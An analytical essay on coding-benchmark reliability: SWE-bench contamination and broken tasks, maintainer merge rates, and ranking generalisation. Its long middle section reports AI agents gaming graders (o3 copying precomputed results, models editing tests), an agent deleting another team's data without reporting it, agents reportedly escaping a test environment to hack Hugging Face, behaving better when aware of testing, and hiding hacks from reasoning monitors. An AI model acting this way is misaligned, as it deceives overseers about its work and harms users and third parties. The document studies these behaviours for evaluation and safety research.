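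These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks produced such examples. A model may also not use, when solving a task, what it can recite after 15 turns of prompting. OpenAI says, without giving a figure, that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. That would matter most on faulty tasks such as the pylint one, where a model has almost no other way to learn the name `get_annotation`. A capable model can solve a sound task without remembering the fix.

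OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them.

### Scores above the ceiling

Six weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, who had used the benchmark to track progress, wrote, "I wasn't even sure getting 93.9% was possible." By June, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). It must have passed about 60 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible, even if it solved all 418 sound ones.

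Anthropic had anticipated the suspicion and checked for memorisation. Notes on its system card (the report a company publishes with a new model), titled *SWE-bench*, describe the method. A Claude model compared each of the tested model's fixes with the human one and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised it. Verbatim code and distinctive comments counted as evidence, but overlap that any competent programmer would have produced did not. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks, using increasingly strict thresholds. *Section 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, reports that pass rates stayed stable and Mythos Preview kept its lead at every threshold.

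If wholesale copying explained the lead, the lead should have shrunk as the copied fixes were removed, so the check is fairly good evidence that the newer model was the better programmer. It's weaker evidence about the faulty tasks, because a model can pass the pylint test by remembering a single function name and writing everything else itself, and the auditor would have little reason to flag that. The check also doesn't show how much of a score of 93.9% comes from such knowledge, since it was meant to explain the difference between models.

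Part of the answer may be that the engineers were too pessimistic. A strong model has seen a lot of code by the same maintainers, and may guess what they would have named a function or which related bugs they would have fixed at the same time. That skill is useful to somebody working on the project, but it is different from solving the problem in the description.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had published the previous autumn. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The code changes are much larger than in Verified, averaging 107 lines across four files.

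Scale had tried to fix both problems with the benchmark's predecessor. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code. Scale hoped this would deter companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups. OpenAI had thrown out vague tasks. Scale instead had experts write a clearer description and a list of requirements for each, so that a model could pass the tests without guessing at unstated requirements.

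At first the benchmark looked very hard. The top model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the 731 public tasks. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%, which R&D World attributes to Claude Mythos 5.

Some of that rise does not come from better models. Scale's leaderboard now lists GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 41.8%. Scale limited some runs to 50 turns and a fixed cost, and allowed others 250 turns with no cost limit. Scores also depend on the program that connects a model to the files and tools. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4-mini solved 38.3% of the tasks with a plain command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex.

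OpenAI then audited Pro too, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the public tasks. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and, in July 2026, withdrew the recommendation it had made in February.

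Two of the faults were familiar. Some tests demanded unstated details, and some descriptions left out something the tests required. Other descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a task from the OpenLibrary project whose description called for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. The last fault was that some tests barely checked the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

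OpenAI had an interest in the outcome of its audit. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on Pro, more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best, and that the audit appeared in the same week as OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June, for its own reasons.

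### Points that come from broken tasks

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one scores 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 10.3 points from broken tasks. In general, for a broken share $b$ and a score $S$, the smallest possible share of broken tasks that the model passed is

$$\frac{S-(1-b)}{b}$$

The table applies this to both benchmarks. The last score is from the system card of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, as quoted by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

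| Benchmark and share judged broken | Score | Points from broken tasks, at least | Broken tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, 16.4% | 80.9% | 0 | 0% |
| Verified, 16.4% | 95.5% | 11.9 | 73% |
| Pro, 30% | 80.3% | 10.3 | 34% |
| Pro, 30% | 93.0% | 23.0 | 77% |

These are minimums, since they assume that the model passes every sound task. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact count of broken tasks. For the score of 80.3%, at least 7.7 points come from broken tasks by the agents' count, and at least 14.4 by the engineers' count.

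The most innocent explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests are lenient. This can't be the full explanation, because the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in just 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if a model passed every one of these tasks, at least 5 of the 14.4 points would have to come from tasks with some other fault. For Fable 5.2, the same calculation gives nearly 18 points, so it must have passed at least 72% of the tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made them unfairly hard.

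Models may have produced some of these passes from memory, though OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. Some models also found the human fix during the test. The Center for AI Safety reports that it was sometimes available in the project's stored history or online, and Artificial Analysis dropped Pro because some models had copied solutions from that history. (Agents that tamper with the tests are a related problem.) As with Verified, a strong model may also guess the hidden requirement, or the auditors may have called a task broken when it was merely awkward.

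Scale's own repair suggests that the auditors and the benchmark's makers do not fully agree. In September 2026 Scale released a checked version of the public set with 642 tasks, according to *SWE-bench Pro*, a guide to the leaderboards by the software vendor Morph. If these come from the original 731, the new version keeps at least 111 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents had judged broken, so Scale must have repaired them or considered them fair. FutureSearch reports that models have reached the high 90s on cleaned versions such as this one, so the broken tasks probably didn't make today's best models look much better at this kind of task than they are. They did more damage to comparisons, since a gap of several points between two models could come entirely from tasks that measure something else.

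### What test errors do to a score

Suppose a model writes correct code for a share $c$ of tasks. The tests wrongly reject a share $f$ of correct programs and wrongly accept a share $g$ of incorrect ones. The score is then

$$S=c\,(1-f)+(1-c)\,g$$

ClawdBytes' *DeepSWE crowns GPT-5.5 and finds Claude Opus exploiting a benchmark loophole* (2026) reports that Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated that Pro's tests rejected correct programs 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. At those rates, a programmer who is always right would score 76%, one who is right half the time about 42%, and one who is never right 8.5%. An improvement of ten percentage points in the share of correct programs would raise the score by only 6.75 points.

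Several models have scored well above 76% since then, so one pair of error rates can't hold for all of them. The rates vary because whether a test wrongly rejects a program depends on the program. A model that predicts the maintainers' habits, or has memorised their code, has a lower rate of false fails because its correct programs are more likely to fit the tests. Since the error rates differ between models, they can change the order of the ranking, whereas uniform rates would only compress the gaps between scores. Datacurve says both rates are below 1.2% on its own benchmark, but its estimates for that benchmark and for its rival's need independent confirmation.

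### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Even a test that is always right about whether a program works leaves out much of what users want, because other people have to read the code, maintain it and build on it. In a small 2025 study of one model and 18 tasks, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had its own reviewers judge programs that passed their tests, and warned that automatic scoring might overestimate real performance (METR, 2025). In March 2026 it published a better study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026).

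METR paid four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five AI models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The reviewers didn't know who or what had written each change, and decided whether they would merge it (add it to the project's official code). They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had originally merged all of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds, so METR expressed every model's result as a share of this baseline. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, METR counts that as 50%.

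After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed every test.

Some rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke something else, so they were false passes in the strict sense. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Whether these count as correct depends partly on the maintainers' opinion.

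METR also converted both results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The researchers stand by the large gap, but the exact lengths are uncertain because most tasks in Verified are short. They also found weak evidence that merge rates were improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result weakened when they looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

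The agents in METR's study had one attempt and couldn't revise their work, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainers and tries again. Better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints about style. METR therefore concludes that a score of 60% on Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of such reports unaided, but not that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, where a single maintainer reviewed everything, so one person's strictness may have had a sizeable effect.

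METR found less evidence than OpenAI's audit of tests rejecting valid fixes, but the two studied different samples. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. METR's sample included failures by older models, which often got the code wrong, while OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. As models improve, faulty tests will account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

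Newer models haven't closed the gap between working code and good code. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the company Snorkel, gives two scores: a basic solve rate that ignores design, and a "tasteful" solve rate that also takes account of a judge's view of the code's quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports these results from July 2026.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
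|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on one measure and last on the other. METR had also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. But the judge of taste is another proxy, and training models against it could lead to overoptimisation.

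### The replacements

OpenAI did not name a successor to Pro. It traced the faults in both benchmarks to the way their makers collected the tests. Programmers had written those tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI asked for new benchmarks with tasks that experienced developers write specifically for benchmarking.

DeepSWE is one of these. Human experts vetted its 113 problems, which cover five programming languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that the benchmark's short prompts leave room for many acceptable solutions. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in June 2026, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, although the models hadn't changed.

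DeepSWE didn't stay in the index for long either. The index's current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, averages three other tests: one with questions about a codebase, one with command-line tasks, and one based on FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin.

FrontierCode comes closest to what METR's maintainers did. Experienced open-source maintainers write down in advance what would make a change to their project acceptable. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the other criteria add to the score according to their weight. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5%, compared with 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro. The gap reflects harder tasks as well as stricter marking.

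A score of this kind is also harder to interpret than a pass rate. According to *Coding Agent Index 方法论*, the Chinese version of the index's methodology, Artificial Analysis gives a solution zero if it fails any blocking check and otherwise between 70% and 100%. An average of 45% could therefore mean that 45% of attempts scored 100% or that about 64% scored 70%, with the rest scoring zero in either case.

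ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, avoids hidden function names. As Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains, a model gets a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the manual, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can use any language or structure, because the tests compare only what the two programs do. An AI agent wrote the tests, and each had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. A model solves a task only if its program passes every test. The 200 programs include SQLite, a widely used database, and the video tool FFmpeg. The original's behaviour defines what is correct, including any accidental quirks, but the tests can sample only part of it. The programs are also open source, so the code of some of them may have been in the models' training data.

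A new benchmark can be as faulty as an old one, and months can pass before anyone notices, while companies use its scores to choose products. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also publish audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. On Verified, the second score would have covered the 418 tasks that OpenAI's audit did not find faulty, and readers could have seen how much of a model's lead came from the other 82.

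## Coding agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

The faults in SWE-bench were mistakes by the people who wrote or collected the tests. But even when a test is sound, a coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files, can get a high score without doing the intended task, for example by rewriting the test. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Reinforcement learning against automatic checks

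Developers train coding agents partly by trial and error. The model attempts a programming task many times, and a script runs the tests on each attempt. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. Training then makes the actions in the rewarded attempts more likely. Nobody has to read the code, so a developer can run a huge number of attempts.

A coding agent has more ways to influence its grade than a chatbot that only writes an answer, because the computer it works on may also hold the tests, the scoring program and even the right answer. The agent can write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results but doesn't work for anything else. It can also alter the tests or the scoring, or find a stored answer and copy it. Wang and colleagues rank exploitation in four levels: padding an answer, inventing the working behind it, exploiting a judge's blind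 spots, and tampering with tests and tools.

An honest solution and a successful exploit earn the same reward, so training has no reason to prefer the honest one. Suppose the starting model solves a task honestly with probability $c$ and exploits the grader with probability $x$. The ideal solution for training with a KL penalty keeps the ratio between them fixed, so once the failures have gone, the share of exploits is

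$$\frac{x}{c+x}$$

If $x$ is 2%, exploits make up about 3% of the trained model's answers to an easy task that it solved honestly 60% of the time before training, and 67% of its answers to a hard task that it solved honestly only 1% of the time. Real training doesn't follow the ideal solution exactly, but the example shows why a developer who sets very hard tasks needs a very good grader.

### METR's tests of o3

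METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o3 and other models on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program looked up the correct result that the scoring system had already calculated and interfered with the measurement of its running time.

o3 exploited the grader in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, exploits were more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder, and the software connecting the model to them was different. The figures come from an early version of o3, but the released version behaved similarly.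 METR saw the same kind of behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The true rates may be higher. METR searched for suspicious runs by flagging implausibly high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. To compare the two methods, it applied both to a set of runs by an older Claude model. It found five exploits in total, but only two of them with both methods.

o3's reward hacking is hard to explain as ignorance of what users want. That explanation fits older examples better, such as a program trained to play a boat-racing game, which had no information about what its designers wanted. After o3 planned to copy the precalculated result, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so it did not recognise every exploit as contrary to the user's intention.

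METR then added instructions to one task, such as telling o3 not to cheat or to solve it in the intended way. These had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to exploit the grader in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs, although it may have realised the story was invented. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. Participants had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

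o3 received no reward for its scores in the tests. METR takes the model's behaviour as evidence that exploits had earned rewards during training in similar environments.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Measuring reward hacking usually requires judging whether a surprising solution is clever or dishonest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tasks whose written descriptions and tests contradict each other. For example, a description may ask for a function that counts certain numbers, where the correct count is 2 but the altered test expects 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if it finds a faulty one. An agent can pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

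ImpossibleBench alters the tests for 103 hard algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task has a "one-off" version, in which one expected value is wrong, and a "conflicting" version, in which two tests demand different results from the same code. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that neither the original human fix nor an unchanged program could pass.

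GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off algorithm problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used less direct methods, such as code that gave different answers when a test made the same call twice.

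Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, whereas in the calculation above, hard tasks led to more exploits. The two results are compatible because none of the impossible tasks can be passed honestly, so difficulty can't make cheating relatively more attractive. An agent may also need to understand a task quite well before it can fake a solution.

ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when it can't pass the tests honestly, so GPT-5's 76% cheating rate doesn't apply to ordinary programming tasks, which it can usually pass without cheating. A programmer whose tests contradict the description might also reasonably assume that the description is out of date, and *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of reward hacking, describes the right behaviour on ambiguous problems as debatable. The explicit instructions in ImpossibleBench largely answer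 this objection, because an agent can still stop and report that the test seems right.

### Rates in late 2026

The newest independent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Most of the rates in this table come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker itself.

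| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's figures include behaviour other than exploiting a grader. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, a rate of 0.8% would be one run out of 125, and 4.1% would be about five. The order of the leading models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom could not.

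*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all of them cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, whereas o3 had readily said that its plan went against the user's intention. METR points out that a model may treat cybersecurity tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. Even so, this behaviour can do real damage. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

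A low rate may also mean that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, which come from one task, tentative. On the researcher's wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan reports the same rate for both models.

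cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure from Anthropic's system card for the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model found that the tested model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, the system card contains little or nothing about whether such choices made the model look better or worse.

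### Exploits that spread to other misconduct

Many of these exploits are a nuisance rather than a danger, because the resulting code plainly doesn't work. But Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) found that when a model learned to exploit graders during training, it also began to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model during training that the exploit was permitted reduced this wider misconduct.

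Permission may help because it changes what the model learns from the exploit, even though the exploit and the reward stay the same. Without permission, the model earns its reward by doing something it can tell its developers don't want, and training may reinforce that more general disposition, whereas a model that has permission is following instructions. Wang and colleagues offer a related account, in which the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and this habit carries over to other evaluators and tasks.

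Permission doesn't fix the code, and a developer who grants it still has a grader that accepts worthless programs. The improvement may also be shallow. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misconduct behind triggers in the context, so that a model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a trigger appears. More than one study supports the finding that cheating spreads to other misconduct. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training again went on to more serious misbehaviour.

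### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to see how a model got its result. In the cases it examined during a pilot with OpenAI, METR found that o3's reasoning openly described exploits. So an obvious remedy is to penalise any attempt whose reasoning mentions a shortcut.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty on shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any model that Google released. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of online posts, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks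 that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those figures suggest that the hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement.

The written reasoning failed as a proxy in the same way as the tests. Passing tests are evidence that code works, but an agent can make them pass without writing working code. Reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut is evidence of honest work, but a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it. This is causal Goodhart, in which training changes the proxy without affecting the goal.

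Penalising a model for mentioning its hacks can hide hacks even when it reduces them. Suppose a model starts with 30% honest successes, 30% honest failures, 36% hacks that it mentions and 4% silent hacks. A pass earns one point, mentioning a hack loses one point, and $\beta$ is 0.5, so each extra point multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4.

| After training | Mentioned hacks | Silent hacks | Honest successes | Honest failures |
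|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 49% | 5% | 41% | 5% |
| With the penalty | 11% | 9% | 70% | 9% |

The penalty more than halves the number of hacks, but those that remain are much harder to find, and the number that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning rises. Google's figures don't show whether its penalty also prevented some hacks, because training that rewards passes would tend to increase hacking anyway. They do show that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often, because in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before.

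In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. METR had warned of this problem 16 months earlier and recommended that developers who catch an exploit fix the scoring function instead of punishing the model.

### How well the remedies work

Zhong and colleagues measured several remedies on the conflicting versions of their tasks.

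| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, algorithm problems | 92% → 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% → 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% → 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% → 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% → 12% |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 38% → 33% |

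The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on the algorithm problems. Under the loosest version, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time, even though it forbade changing the tests. The strictest version told models to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape the code around it. It worked better than METR's requests not to cheat, perhaps because those gave o3 no acceptable alternative to a good score. Letting the model call for a person also gives it an alternative to cheating, and this worked well for OpenAI's models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

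Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Hidden tests also failed sound programs in SWE-bench for using a different function name from the one the tests called. Letting the agent read the tests but not change them restored the scores on the original tasks. This helped most with Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing tests, but it did not prevent agents from writing code that detects a test and returns the expected result.

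These results and *EvilGenie* give some support to the view that reward hacking is an engineering fault that better graders will remove. *EvilGenie* found much more reward hacking on problems where the expected output was arbitrary or contradicted the description. An agent can hardly pass such problems without reward hacking, and a developer can throw them out. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% in Gray Swan's test also suggests that a company can greatly reduce reward hacking if it tries.

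Wang and colleagues disagree, and call reward hacking a structural problem rather than a bug. Any grader reduces a complex goal to a simple score, so many different behaviours earn the same score, and some will be easier than the intended one. A better grader allows fewer of these behaviours, but a more capable model finds more of them.

The engineering view seems right about particular exploits but too hopeful about the problem as a whole. Developers can only fix faults that someone has noticed, and faults get harder to notice as the work gets more complicated. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models check transcripts for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the algorithm problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted a solution that contradicted the task because the agent had justified it as "backward compatibility".

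On the hard task, the model solves the problem honestly 1% of the time and exploits the grader 2% of the time. If such a monitor caught 65% of the exploits and cancelled their reward during training, the earlier formula implies that the share of exploits in the trained model would fall from 67% to 41%. All the remaining exploits would be of the kind the monitor misses.

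## Do benchmark scores carry over to new questions and real users?

People can conclude too much from a benchmark score even when the test is sound and the model doesn't cheat. If one model scores 90% and another 80%, they may conclude that the first model is better, that it will get about nine in ten new questions right, or that people will do better with its help. These are claims about rank, level and benefit, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

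### Two famous tests, rebuilt

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the leading benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Its test photographs were public, and researchers tuned their models on them for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) to find out whether this tuning had made the test unreliable. They took the photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions for choosing them.

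Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracies well:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2$$

with both accuracies in per cent. A model that scored 80% on the old test would be expected to score 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would get 57.5%. The ten-point lead grows to eleven.

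The newest models tended to lose slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If years of tuning had fitted the models to particular photographs, the newest should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount, but they think the new photographs were a little harder. When they used only the pictures that crowd workers had chosen most often, the average score rose by 2 points instead of falling by 12.

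The size of ImageNet's original test probably helped limit how much luck could raise the top score. It has 50,000 photographs, so the score of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of only 0.18 percentage points. If researchers tried 1,000 equally good models and kept the top scorer, luck would add at most about 0.6 points to its score. On a test with 500 questions, such as SWE-bench Verified, luck could add almost 6 points.

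A large test gives no such protection if the answers are in the training data. To check for this in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). The writers matched GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Other workers, shown four old problems and a new one, picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. They also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old in 15 minutes, so the new set wasn't harder for people.

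Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models dropped, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic barely dropped. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests that these models had partly memorised those problems. But even the models that dropped most could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of the new problems right.

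Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems. Because a leaderboard ranks models by score, those with inflated scores are likely to end up near the top. The top few places can therefore be unreliable even when the overall order is sound.

### Hardt's case for rankings

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt concludes that benchmarks are good for ranking models even though their absolute scores mean little. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

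A simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration shows how scores can fall while the order stays the same. Each image classifier has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the questions follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty, and the expected accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

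where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. More skill always means a higher score, whatever the difficulty. With $\sigma=1$, models with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86% and 76% on a test of average difficulty 0. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 76% and 64%.

If the weaker model had memorised the answers to half the questions it would otherwise miss, it would score 88% on the old test and take the lead, but it would still get 64% on a new one. Rankings carry over to new questions when models differ mainly in one general skill, but may not when some models were prepared specifically for the test.

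Hardt accepts that this is a problem for language models, since only the companies know what they trained their models on. A worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. He proposes giving every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) trained 61 open models on practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it.

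They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after equal preparation. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs before equal preparation and 88% after, on average.

This is good evidence that unequal preparation distorts rankings. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models that vary so much in size are easier to rank than close rivals. The method also ranks models by what they could do after further training. That is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own task, but less useful to a chatbot subscriber, who gets the model as its maker prepared it.

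When a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can also change which model leads. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join, finishing last on the tasks that A won but between B and A on the third. A's rank on the third task drops from 2 to 4 and its average becomes 2, so B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt says that adding weak models can reorder the top contenders on popular benchmarks in this way.

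His last worry is who will mark the answers once models are better than the people who test them. Models used as judges are biased in their own favour. Researchers can correct this bias with some human labels, but when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### Rankings of current models

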